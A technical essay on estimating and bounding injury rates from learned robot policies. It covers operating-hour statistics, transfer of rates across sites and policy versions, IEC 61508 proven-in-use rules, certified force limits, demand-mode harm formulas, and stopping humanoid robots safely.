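Operator interventions can make a policy seem safer than it is. Suppose a policy runs for 1,000 hours with a technician watching, who steps in 40 times, and no hazardous event occurs. The upper bound on the hazard rate is then 0.003 per hour. But if one intervention in ten prevented a hazardous event, the policy alone would have caused about four, or 0.004 per hour. The record covers the policy and the technician together, but the policy will later run without the technician. A cautious builder counts every intervention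 as an event unless a review shows otherwise. Counting all 40 raises the bound about 17 times, to 0.052 per hour. Replaying each intervention in simulation, without the technician, may show that most of them did not prevent a hazardous event.

Pooling hours across policy versions can cause a similar confusion. If 1,000 hours cover ten versions of 100 hours each, and the only three events happened under the first version, the pooled rate is 0.003 per hour, which is too low for the first version. The only direct evidence for the tenth version is 100 hours without an event, which gives an upper bound of 0.03 per hour. A developer might reasonably argue that the policy has improved since the first version, but the argument rests on the engineering, because the tenth version's hours are too few to prove it. An operating log therefore needs to record the policy version and whether a person was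 within reach for every hour and every intervention.

### What driverless taxis have that robot arms lack

The most convincing field evidence for a learned system comes from driverless taxis. In a 2025 paper, researchers at Waymo led by Kristofer Kusano compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. They counted only miles with nobody behind the wheel, so no safety driver could intervene. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human baseline in all three categories: any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury. For injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the reduction was 96%, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

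Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, whose cars they assess, but outsiders can check much of their work. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, so Waymo can't leave out the bad ones. The mileage used to calculate the crash rate is public, but it comes from Waymo. The human baseline comes from police crash reports and state traffic data for the same vehicle types, road types and places. It misses crashes that nobody reported to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Robot builders today have no equivalent of the mandatory crash reports, the published mileage or the human baseline.

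At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, 56.7 million miles is about 3.8 million hours, or 1,900 working years of bench testing. That was still too little driving to compare death rates. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driver with the same rate would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. The miles also span many software releases, so the result describes the service over several years and doesn't give a rate for the latest version.

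The comparison shows whether the cars crash less often than human drivers, but not whether the remaining crashes are acceptable, which a machinery risk assessment has to judge. A similar comparison for a robot at a workbench would require data on how often a human colleague hands over a knife point first, and nobody seems to have counted this.

The nearest substitute is the general accident rate. ASU's *Unfallrisiko bei der Arbeit 2024 erneut zurückgegangen* (2025), a report in a German occupational medicine journal, gives 20.61 accidents per 1,000 full-time workers in 2024. Germany's insurers count accidents that keep someone off work for more than three days. At about 1,600 hours a year per worker, that is about one accident from any cause every 78,000 hours.

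The earlier bench example assumed 0.0002 cuts per hour. If 15% of them led to a long absence, as in the Ohio claims, the robot would cause one such injury about every 33,000 hours. That is more than twice the rate of all German work accidents combined, and the assembler would still face the ordinary risks of the job too.

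## Carrying a measured rate to another site, task or policy version

An error rate measured for a handover policy at one bench may not hold at another. The error probability per handover is p = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …, where wᵢ is the share of handovers that occur under condition i and eᵢ is the policy's error rate under that condition. The site determines the shares, so moving the policy to another site changes them. A new task or a retrained network changes the error rates too.

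### One policy at two benches

The table divides the work into three conditions, with invented numbers. Poor light includes new tools in poor light, so no handover counts twice.

| Condition | Chance of event B | Share at bench 1 | Share at bench 2 | Contribution at bench 1 | Contribution at bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known tools, good light | 0.02% | 97% | 70% | 0.019% | 0.014% |
| New tools, good light | 0.5% | 2% | 20% | 0.010% | 0.100% |
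| Poor light | 1% | 1% | 10% | 0.010% | 0.100% |
| All handovers | | 100% | 100% | 0.039% | 0.214% |

At 20 handovers an hour, an unsafe handover happens about once in 127 hours at the first bench and about once in 23 hours at the second. The rate is more than five times higher at the second bench, even though the policy is the same. Known tools make up 70% of the handovers there but account for only 7% of the unsafe ones.

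Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, produced the same effect in simulation. A Franka arm with a scripted controller, rather than a learned policy, picked up and placed objects that varied in friction, mass, size and five other parameters. In 10,000 attempts spread evenly over the ranges, it succeeded 33.3% of the time. Kim then ran 10,000 more in the ranges where the first round had shown middling results, and success rose to 63.9%. Neither figure is a success rate for any factory, because no factory's parts follow either mix.

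### A condition nobody tested

Suppose the second bench also has a polished steel tray, used in 2% of handovers, and the first bench had nothing like it. No trial limits the policy's error rate with that tray, so the builder has to assume the worst plausible one:

claimed rate ≥ untested share × worst plausible rate

If the policy might fail every time in untested conditions, the builder can't claim a rate below 2% per handover, or one event in two and a half hours, even if the policy never fails in other conditions. To claim less than one event in 100 hours, the builder would have to keep untested conditions below one handover in 2,000.

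A policy that usually succeeds at one site could plausibly fail every attempt at another. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) tested two policies on a real arm with and without mirrors in the scene, with ten attempts per task and condition. Both policies stacked blocks in 80% of attempts without mirrors and in none with a mirrored tabletop. These were failures to finish the task, which may or may not have been dangerous.

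Sixty handovers with the steel tray without a hazardous event would lower the tray's worst plausible rate to about 5%, and the floor's to one event in 50 hours. Replacing the tray is cheaper than running those trials. A light sensor that stops the arm in poor light would remove that condition from the mix.

### How far performance drops

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) is one of the most careful tests of changed conditions. The Toyota Research Institute team trained large behavior models, which are single policies that learn many tasks, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It ran nearly 2,700 real rollouts and reported 1,800 of them. The evaluators didn't know which policy was running.

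The team tested policies in normal conditions, at robot stations that had supplied no fine-tuning data for the task, and with at least five unfamiliar versions of each key object. Success fell on most tasks in the changed conditions. Policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one held up better than policies trained on that one task alone. In simulation, they were clearly ahead on 3 of 16 tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 in changed ones. The team avoided changes that would have made many starting positions fail, because such tests do little to show which policy is better, but a builder looking for hazards needs to know about those changes.

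The task matters too. With no fine-tuning, the same network turned a real mug upright in 56% of attempts but put a kiwi in the centre of the table in only 20%. It often handled the wrong object, so at the bench it could pick up a knife when the assembler asked for a spanner.

Changing only the scoring rule can change a measured rate. A fine-tuned policy succeeded in 88% of real attempts at the mug task, with an operator deciding when to stop. When the team applied the time limit from its simulations to the same rollouts, the success rate fell to 50%. *X2Real* (2026) lists differences in protocol, hardware and environment as obstacles to reproducing results across institutions.

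Other tests give figures before and after a change, shown here as failure rates.

| Policy | Change | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four real tasks | Upright mirror | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| π0.5, four real tasks | Mirrored tabletop | 22.5% | 72.5% |
| FastWAM, four real tasks | Mirrored tabletop | 40% | 90% |
| X-VLA-WidowX | "Stacked support" | 40% | 69% |
| CogACT-Base | "Stacked support" | 79% | 78% |

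The last two rows come from *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), and each figure is based on 288 attempts. The change that lowered one policy's success rate by 28 percentage points made no measurable difference to the other, which was already failing most of the time. A builder therefore can't assume that their own policy will drop by the amount measured for someone else's.

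Changing the robot can matter less. In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) ran one trained policy for picking up objects on four arms, adapting only the gripper mount and the motion controller. The policy succeeded in 83%, 79%, 83% and 70% of attempts. The lowest rate was on the UR3e, which has a short reach, and the margins of error overlap. Tests at three outside institutions gave broadly similar results.

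Repeating the same test changes the result much less than mirrors do. *RoboDojo* (2026) evaluated three policies three times each on 18 real tasks, and the overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, although single tasks varied more.

None of these figures can serve as a multiplier for event B. A 22.5% failure rate can rise at most 4.4-fold before it reaches 100%, while an event that happens once in 2,000 handovers could become up to 2,000 times as common.

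### Mapping failures by friction and mass

Kim's simulations go further than before-and-after figures, because they locate the conditions in which the arm fails. A formula fitted to 20,000 attempts gives the friction coefficient at which half of them succeed, for an object of mass m in kilograms:

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This is 0.43 for a 100 g object. For a 1 kg object it is 0.82, although the paper's text gives 0.62. A builder who knows the weight and surface of each tool could use such a map to predict which ones will cause trouble.

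The 50% line is too lenient for a hazard. By the same formula, 6% of attempts with a 100 g object still fail at the highest friction tested. Above a friction of about 0.77, the most common failure was a collision, while at most lower levels it was the arm running out of time. Switching to rubber-coated handles could therefore reduce dropped tools and leave collisions as the main problem.

The map describes a scripted controller, and Kim has not yet checked it against a real robot. Seven learned models all scored zero on a separate set of 68 simulated industrial scenarios. One was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which Kim had fine-tuned to 97.65% success in a different simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences between the simulators and rules out a software fault because the scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. But that controller did not use the step that converts the learned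 models' outputs into arm movements, and Kim suspects a scaling error in that step for one of the models. Either the simulator differences or a software fault could explain the zero scores.

### Reweighting the old trials

If the builder knows the rate in each condition, the table's method gives the rate at any site with a known mix. Usually the builder has only a clean record. Say the first bench ran for 300 hours without event B: 5,820 handovers with known tools, 120 with new tools and 60 in poor light. The 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.05% per handover there, or one event in 100 hours. For the second bench, the data are still compatible with all the risk sitting in whichever condition has the fewest trials relative to its new share, so the bound becomes

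bound = 3 × the largest value of (new share ÷ trials in that condition)

Handovers with new tools make up 20% of the work at the second bench, and the first bench recorded 120 of them without an event. Handovers in poor light make up 10%, and the first bench recorded 60 without an event. Dividing each share by its count gives 0.00167 in both cases. Three times that figure is the upper bound, 0.5% per handover, or one event in ten hours. The 300 clean hours at the first bench therefore give the same bound as 30 clean hours at the second.

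The builder can reuse results from the first bench. Supporting the original bound at the second bench takes 4,200 handovers with known tools, 1,200 with new ones and 600 in poor light. The first bench has already supplied more than enough with known tools. The missing 1,620 handovers take 81 hours to run, instead of 300 for the full set, and will support the bound if they too are free of hazardous events.

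Reweighting assumes that the error rate within each condition is the same at both sites. This assumption fails if "poor light" means dusk at one bench and a flickering tube at the other. The builder must also know how often each condition occurs at the new site, which a week of video can show before the robot arrives.

Dividing conditions more finely makes the assumption safer but requires more testing. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested a fine-tuned policy on a real arm at every reachable combination of three factors, including table height and camera position, at about a minute per test. A supplier could publish results for each combination, and each buyer could weight them by how often those conditions occur at their own site. But with five settings per factor, three factors make 125 combinations and eight make 390,625, which would take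 about 6,500 hours to test once each.

### Pooling several sites

A hierarchical model suits a supplier with several installed robots. It treats each site as having its own rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates the distribution and the individual rates together. Suppose four benches run for 100 hours each and record 1, 1, 1 and 5 unsafe handovers. The average is 0.02 per hour, but the counts vary about twice as much as chance alone would produce, so the sites probably differ. A common choice for the distribution of rates is the gamma distribution, and matching it to these counts gives

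estimate for a site = (2 + its events) / (100 + its hours)

The model estimates a rate of 0.015 per hour for the three quiet benches instead of 0.01, and 0.035 for the busy one instead of 0.05. Each estimate moves part of the way towards the average, and it moves less for a site with more hours. For a fifth bench with no data, the model gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.047 per hour. After 100 hours there without a hazardous event, that limit falls to 0.024. The fifth bench's own hours alone would give a limit of 0.030.

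The gain is small and depends on the assumption that the new site resembles a random draw from the same population. That may not hold, because pilot customers often have tidier benches and better lighting than others. Four sites are also too few to estimate well how much sites differ, so the limits are less certain than they look.

Published tests rarely contain the data for such a model. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) notes that robots of the same model differ in hardware and calibration, and it tested its policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials per task on each. For estimating differences between robots, that is a sample size of two. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) does not measure reproducibility between robot cells because each task ran on only one cell. *RoboArena* (2025) uses many evaluators in different places, but it collects comparisons between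 pairs of policies, which produce a ranking and not a hazard rate per site.

### Allowing for a limited change

A builder who can't list the conditions may still be able to put an upper bound on how much the mix changes. If no situation becomes more than G times as common at the new site, the new rate is at most G times the old one. Between the two benches, new tools and poor light both become ten times as common, so G is 10 and the new rate is at most 0.39% per handover, compared with a true rate of 0.21%.

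This method doesn't require a separate rate for each condition, but G must hold for every situation that matters, including those nobody has thought of. If a situation can occur at the new site but never occurs at the old one, G is infinite.

Another version limits the share of handovers that differ between the sites and adds that share to the measured rate. In the example, the mixes differ by 27 percentage points, so the upper limit on the new site's rate would be about 27%, which is too high to be useful for a rare event. This method helps only when nearly all of the work stays the same.

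### What proven in use requires

Functional safety has a procedure for reusing operating history, known as a proven-in-use claim. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) lists the minimum evidence under IEC 61508:

- a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones
- a way to assess from those data whether the device suits its intended use
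- evidence that the application is clearly comparable
- recorded hours in use
- evidence of the manufacturer's management, quality and configuration control

Omron, an automation supplier, cites the clause of IEC 61508-2 that requires earlier conditions of use to be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ in any way, a claim based on the earlier use also needs analysis and testing.

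These rules cover parts of safety functions, so they don't require a builder to prove anything about the policy, but they make a good checklist. For a learned policy, the configuration includes the trained network, the cameras and their positions, the gripper and the execution settings. The two versions in the handover study by Xu and colleagues differed only in execution settings, yet one had more collisions.

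Comparable use is hard to establish because the standards describe it only in words. EEMUA's *Prior use*, a definition from an engineering users' association, requires data from "very similar applications". RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, objects to the wording "sufficiently similar" in the software requirements of IEC 61508-3. In its example, a program with half a million hours and no recorded error moves to hardware with new peripheral chips, and the hours still count under the standard. Even accepting all those hours, they support only a claim of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour at 95% confidence. For a policy, the builder can measure similarity by the largest increase in any condition's share and the share of conditions nobody has tested.

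### Hours from an earlier version

*Use of Trusted and Verified Software Elements*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, ties field history to an exact software version, build and configuration. The history carries over through a product refresh only if the version stays the same. Retraining changes the configuration, so on this strict view a retrained policy starts with zero hours of field history.

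The Toyota results support the strict view. In normal conditions, fine-tuning clearly improved 5 of 16 simulated tasks, but on another, turning a cup upside down, it left the policy substantially worse than the starting network. The fine-tuned policy succeeded 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 attempts the arm never left its starting position. The team also found a coding error in how it had scaled the training data. Correcting it made little difference in normal conditions but improved 4 of 16 tasks in changed conditions, so the two versions would have looked equivalent in a quick check under normal conditions. Training is also partly random, and the team's intervals cover only the networks it tested, not what another training run on the same data would produce.

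The argument for giving a new version partial credit for the old one's record is that the two share most of their data and design. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian methods, including 2020 work that tries to formalise this argument for a system that replaces an older one or moves to a new environment. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as how likely the new system is to be at least as good as the old, and the method uses the least favourable case consistent with them.

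The old version's test hours then support a bound on the new version only as strongly as the builder believes that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version ran 6,000 hours without event B, which bounds its rate at 0.0005 per hour with 95% confidence, and the builder is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The two chances of being wrong can add up to 15%, so the builder can apply the old bound to the new version with 85% confidence. The 90% is hard to justify. If ten earlier updates never made the hazard rate worse, the chance that the next one does could still be as high as 26%, and showing that it is at most 1% would take about 300 such updates. Each update would also have needed enough trials to detect an increase in a rare hazard.

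Re-testing on matched scenes gives more direct evidence. *CLIFT* (2026) runs 100 rollouts per task after every fine-tuning cycle, always from the same starting layouts, which removes much of the noise from comparisons of success rates. For hazards, the same 3/n limit applies as in paired simulation, with the old version in place of the simulator. If 100 matched rollouts contain no new hazardous event, up to 3% of handovers could still have one.

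The builder can reuse evidence from the old version by feeding the recorded camera images from its 120,000 handovers through the new network and comparing the motions the two versions command. Where the motions match from start to finish, with the same random draws, the new version would have repeated the old handover, so the old evidence still applies. If 1% of handovers differ, those 1,200 situations count as untested. Restaging them takes 60 hours, and if all are safe, the bound returns to 0.0005 per hour.

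This works only if the restaged scenes resemble the recorded ones and the tolerance for a "match" is tight, because small differences in motion can accumulate over a handover. It suits narrow updates best. A full retraining may change half of the handovers, and restaging 60,000 of them would take 3,000 hours, so the builder might do better to collect new hours through a staged rollout.

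## When the policy's errors are caught by a certified safety function

A builder who can't show that the policy has a low error rate can still protect the assembler from some of the policy's errors by using a certified force limit to stop the arm. Each hard contact (event A) is then a demand on the force limit, meaning a situation in which the limit must act to prevent harm. Whether the contact injures the assembler depends on whether the force limit works. The builder can therefore use a policy whose error rate is high and poorly known, but the force limit protects only against errors it can detect.

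### The 10⁻⁵ rule for ordinary controllers

IEC 61508 distinguishes the equipment, its control system and the safety-related systems that reduce the risk (Ladkin, 2008, *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*). At the bench, the arm is the equipment, the policy with its cameras and computer is the control system, and the force limit is a safety-related system. According to Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, a control system can itself count as safety-related if it contributes significantly to safety. Its developers would then have to follow the standard's process requirements, which are hard to apply to a trained network, so the builder has good reason to keep the policy from counting as safety-related.

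Clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1 sets the conditions for doing so. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* reproduces the IEC's summary of these conditions, and the table applies them to the bench.

| Condition | At the bench |
|---|---|
| Allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour | Assume, for example, one hard contact an hour |
| Demonstrate that the controller achieves the rate allowed for | Run trials and compute an upper confidence bound |
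| Determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes | List hard contacts, unsafe handovers and movements that nobody requested |
| Keep the controller separate and independent from every safety-related system | Give the force limit its own sensors, processor and power cut-off |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is the upper limit of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. A builder who wants to claim a lower rate for a controller must treat it as a safety-related system and develop it to a SIL, even if it has already run for a million hours without a dangerous failure.

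For event A, the rule adds no burden for the builder. Suppose the arm makes ten hard contacts in 20 hours of trials, or 0.5 an hour. The 95% upper bound is 0.85 an hour, so the builder can allow for one an hour, a limit the trials have already demonstrated. That rate is 100,000 times the threshold, but the force limit can handle it.

Event B, the unsafe handover of a knife, is harder because no safety function catches the policy's errors. A builder who allows for 0.002 unsafe handovers an hour needs 1,500 hours without one to demonstrate that rate. If somebody later builds a policy that errs once in 10,000 hours, IEC 61508 won't help its developers much. Ladkin reports an objection by the software engineer Martyn Thomas that a safety function needing only that reliability falls under no SIL, so the standard gives no guidance on developing it. ISO 13849-1 partly fills the gap with PL a.

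The separation condition rules out some tempting designs. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's first part, lists the conditions for protective systems to be independent of one another. They must use different methods and different kinds of equipment, must not share parts or services (such as a power supply) whose failure could disable them all, must not share maintenance or test procedures, and must be physically apart. These conditions are also a good checklist for the policy and the force limit. A learned person detector that uses the policy's cameras would fail it, since one dirty lens could both make the arm swing at the assembler and hide the assembler from the detector. A force limit would also fail if the policy's computer could change its trip setting, because an update to the policy might then alter the protection.

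### Low-demand, high-demand and continuous mode

The standards measure a safety function's reliability differently depending on how often it has to act. In low-demand mode, demands come at most once a year, and the measure is PFD, the probability of a dangerous failure per demand. In high-demand mode, demands come more often, and the measure is PFH, the rate of dangerous failures per hour. PFH also applies in continuous mode, where the function keeps the machine safe as part of its normal operation. For example, if the control that holds a heavy arm up against gravity fails, the arm drops even if the policy has made no error.

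At 0.5 hard contacts an hour, the force limit acts about 1,000 times in a working year. Under IEC TS 63394, a 2023 specification on machinery control systems, the demand rate used to choose the mode counts only events that would cause harm without the function, so it may be lower than the actual trip rate. If only one hard contact in 500 would have injured the assembler, that is still two demands a year, which keeps the force limit in high-demand mode. Machinery standards largely leave out low-demand mode. IEC 62061 sets its main requirements for high-demand and continuous mode, and IEC TS 63394 classifies a function that might not act for a whole year as a "rarely activated" high-demand function.

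The choice of measure matters more in process plants. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the example of a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. A valve must open when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical element behind it opens if the valve doesn't. With two demands a year, the valve function needs a PFD of 0.005 or lower, which is SIL 2. With 20 demands a year, it needs a PFD of 0.0005 or lower, which is SIL 3. A requirement stated as PFH stays the same however often the pressure rises.

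These are consistent, even though only one depends on the number of demands, because they are opposite limits of the same formula.

### Deriving the harm rate

Suppose the force limit fails unnoticed at a constant rate of L failures per hour. A test every T hours finds any hidden failure, and the builder repairs it. Demands arrive at random, D per hour on average. An unprotected contact happens when a demand arrives after a hidden failure and before the next test.

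1. The chance that the force limit fails during one test interval is about LT, as long as LT is much smaller than 1.
2. The failure is equally likely at any moment in the interval, so the time s left until the next test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T.
3. The chance that at least one demand arrives in that remaining time is 1 − e^(−Ds).
4. Averaged over all values of s from 0 to T, this chance is 1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT).
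5. Multiplying by LT gives the expected number of unprotected contacts per interval, and dividing by T gives the rate per hour:

harm rate = L × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

The formula counts one contact per hidden failure, on the assumption that the first contact reveals the failure and somebody stops the arm. It also counts every unprotected contact as harmful, which is a conservative assumption.

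When demands are rare, DT is small and e^(−DT) is close to 1 − DT + (DT)²/2. The square bracket is then about DT/2, so the harm rate is about LDT/2, which is the demand rate D times LT/2, the average probability that a function tested every T hours is out of order. When demands are frequent, the fraction inside the bracket approaches zero and the harm rate levels off at L. These limits match the two rules that Lundteigen and colleagues give, in which the hazard rate is either the demand rate times the PFD or the PFH.

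The table uses L = 10⁻⁷ per hour, the best figure within PL d, and a test once per working year of 2,000 hours.

| Demands | DT | Harm rate per hour | LDT/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 years | 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One a year | 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One in 200 hours | 10 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 an hour | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 an hour | 100,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³ |

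At 0.5 demands an hour, event A reaches the assembler unprotected about once in 10 million hours. A policy that made hard contact 100 times less often would lower that rate by only about a tenth, and one that made it 100 times more often would not change the rate. Testing the force limit more often doesn't help much, because the next hard contact comes on average two hours after the limit fails. Even a test at the start of every eight-hour shift would cut the harm rate by only a quarter.

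In the lower rows, the last column gives the rate of unprotected contacts if nobody reacts to the first one and the arm keeps working until the yearly test. At 0.5 demands an hour, that rate is 500 times the harm rate in the third column. The low figure for event A therefore depends on the assembler reporting a contact that should have stopped the arm but didn't.

L covers only random hardware failures. If someone enters the wrong trip setting, the force limit will fail on every demand, and no failure rate includes that error. When demands are frequent, a wrong setting will probably show up in the first hours of supervised use. Lundteigen and colleagues also recommend counting successful responses to real demands as tests, in addition to the regular ones.

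### Errors the force limit can't detect

The same formula does not help with event B, which never trips the force limit. A fairly good policy might cause event B 0.002 times an hour.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy causes it | 0.5 per hour | 0.002 per hour |
| Force limit detects it | Yes | No |
| Reaches the assembler unprotected | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 0.002 per hour |
| Average time between such events | 10 million hours | 500 hours |

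The policy causes event A 250 times as often as event B, yet event B reaches the assembler 20,000 times as often. Most unsafe handovers don't cut anyone, but if one in 50 does, as in the earlier near-miss example, the assembler is cut once in 25,000 hours, still 400 times as often as an unprotected hard contact occurs.

A more reliable force limit would not change this. Moving from PL d to PL e, with L at 10⁻⁸, would lower the combined rate of both events from 0.0020001 to 0.00200001 per hour. The force limit detects 99.6% of the policy's dangerous errors. For the undetected errors to be as rare as the force limit's own failures at PL d, it would have to detect all but one in 5 million of the policy's dangerous errors.

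Fowler makes the general point that some risk would remain even if safety functions never failed, because there are always some hazardous situations they can't fully mitigate. He argues that engineers should work out this minimum risk first, and criticises parts of the rail and aviation sectors for concentrating too much on how reliably safety functions work and too little on how much risk they could remove. A safety file for the bench that reported only "PL d" would have the same fault.

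Fowler's analysis separates two ways in which harm can get past a safety function: the function can fail to operate, or it can operate without effect. The second can also happen within event A. A knife point can break the skin at a force far below a limit set for blunt contact, so the arm can press a blade into a hand without triggering the function. A fast arm may also cause harm before the stop takes effect. The function must finish acting within the time available, which IEC TS 63394 calls the process safety time. The builder should therefore include contacts with a held blade, and contacts too fast for the stop, in event B.

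Fowler lists a third source of harm, a safety function that acts at the wrong time or in the wrong way. At the bench, the force limit might stop the arm while it pins a hand against the edge of the tray, and hold the hand there. This risk would not exist without the force limit, and more frequent stops create more chances for it.

Turning an undetectable error into a demand on the safety function can close some gaps. Suppose the arm must put each knife into a cradle shaped so that a switch closes only when the handle faces the assembler, and a certified interlock keeps the cradle covered until the switch closes. If the arm places a knife the wrong way round, the cover stays closed, so the formula applies to event B as well. Checking the blade's direction by camera would need a learned component inside the safety function, which raises the difficulties that Thumm and colleagues had with their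 motion predictor.

### What frequent demands still damage

The number of hard contacts matters even if the harm rate levels off, because L can rise with the number of stops.

Contactors wear out by switching. The contactor on the circular saw in the earlier example had a B10D of 2 million cycles. If the same part cuts the arm's power at every trip, the formula used there, MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n), gives these results:

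| Trips per hour | Operations per year | MTTFD | Dangerous failures per hour | B10D reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 20,000 years | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,000 years |
| 20 | 40,000 | 500 years | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 years |
| 60 | 120,000 | 167 years | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 years |

At 0.5 trips an hour, the contactor adds about 6% to an L of 10⁻⁷. At 60 trips an hour, a single contactor would use up two thirds of what PL d allows for the entire function, including sensors and logic. It would also need replacing before the end of the 20-year useful life that machinery engineers usually assume. The arm's brakes also wear if they clamp while it is still moving. A controller that stops the arm electronically and keeps the power on avoids much of this wear.

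Frequent demands also make one cheaper design unsuitable. ISO 13849-1 describes a Category 2 function as a single channel that separate equipment tests at intervals, and the standard's simplified calculation assumes at least 100 tests for every demand. With 100 tests per demand, DT in the harm-rate formula is 0.01 and the square bracket is 0.005, so the tests find 99.5% of the channel's failures before the next demand.

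At 0.5 demands an hour, Category 2 therefore requires 50 tests an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That is easy for electronic parts. But if each test opens the contactor, the tests alone add 100,000 operations a year and lower the contactor's MTTFD to 200 years. At 20 demands an hour, a test is needed every 1.8 seconds. The standard also allows testing at the moment of each demand, provided the test can stop the machine before the hazard reaches anyone. That is difficult for a force limit, which acts only after the arm has touched the assembler. A redundant function, in which a second channel still works if the first one fails, is the better choice for a policy that often triggers the safety function.

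The third kind of damage is user frustration. *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article from the robot maker Universal Robots, compares two robots that are identical except that one stops when it presses with a force of 1 N and the other at 50 N. Both are gentle enough under the article's simplified assumptions. But a loose cable or a light touch keeps stopping the more sensitive robot, and its users may get so annoyed that they bypass or disable the safety function.

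The arithmetic supports his concern. Suppose the assembler switches off the force limit for 12 minutes in a working year of 2,000 hours, which is one part in 10,000. At 0.5 hard contacts an hour, unprotected contacts happen 5 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, 500 times the rate from hardware failure. Unlike the formula's harm rate, this rate rises at least in proportion to the policy's error rate. It probably rises faster, because an assembler whose arm stops four times a shift has more reason to switch off the limit than one whose arm stops once a month.

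The stop log needs careful reading because it can contain two kinds of stop. IEC TS 63394 classes a stop that the function triggers by mistake as a safe failure. A stop after a real hard contact isn't a failure of the function, and the remedy is to improve the policy. Raising the trip setting would prevent both kinds, but the builder can raise it only up to the force that the risk assessment allows.

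### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

All of this assumes that a stopped robot is safe. A bench arm comes to rest when the controller cuts its power, but a walking humanoid falls over.

Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens show where certification breaks down in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a feasibility study published in August 2026. They set up a Unitree G1 humanoid to pick and place small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace partly enclosed by a conveyor. A light curtain guards the open side. If somebody breaks the beam or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends the robot a stop command over a wireless link designed for safety signals.

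Engineers can rate everything up to that command with ordinary methods. In a Siemens reference design of the same type, the detecting and deciding parts together have a PFH of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is PL e. That design ends with a pair of contactors that cut the power. The humanoid can't use contactors, so the command goes to software on the robot's own computer, which tells the walking controller to come to a balanced standstill. That computer isn't safety-rated, and nobody has a PFH for this last step, so neither the step nor the complete function has a PL. Ding and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a certified way to carry out the stop on a balancing humanoid, or a dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids.

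The humanoid also fails the separation condition in the 10⁻⁵ rule. The controller that makes it walk must also keep it upright during a stop, which is a safety function. According to *IEC61508 Guide*, any system that carries out a safety function is safety-related, whatever technology it uses. Keeping the robot upright also fits the definition of continuous mode, because a failure is dangerous without any demand. The builder therefore can't treat the walking controller as an ordinary one and rely on a separate function to catch its errors.

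### Learned stopping policies

Researchers are training policies to stop the robot. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, September 2026) presents Safe-Stop, which combines a policy that brings the G1 to a standstill with two networks used to assess whether it can still stop. One network estimates the chance of success from the results of earlier simulated stops. The other estimates how close the robot is to falling from its height, tilt and speed. If both estimates have been favourable over the last few control steps, the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which softens the movement but doesn't keep the robot standing.

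In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts, each starting from a random moment in recordings of human movement. The networks wrongly approved 3.89% of the states in which stopping would fail, and stopping would succeed in 99.78% of the states they approved. If both percentages describe the same attempts, the networks approved only about two thirds of the states in which the robot could have stopped. In the other third, it would have deliberately fallen when it didn't need to. That is a reasonable trade-off for protecting the robot, but for a worker standing beside it, either a failed stop or a deliberate fall could be worse, depending on which way the robot falls.

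In a second experiment, Long and colleagues triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of 59 simulated movements, ten times each. The stop failed in 9 of 510 trials on the movements that their fall-risk network rated easiest, and in 45 of 50 on those it rated hardest. A builder could use such ratings to forbid movements from which the robot can't stop.

Failures of this kind change the arithmetic. A hidden hardware fault exists before the demand arrives, so the harm rate levels off at L. A stopping policy can fail on any demand with all its hardware in order, so the harm rate gains a second term:

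harm rate = L × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)] + D × q

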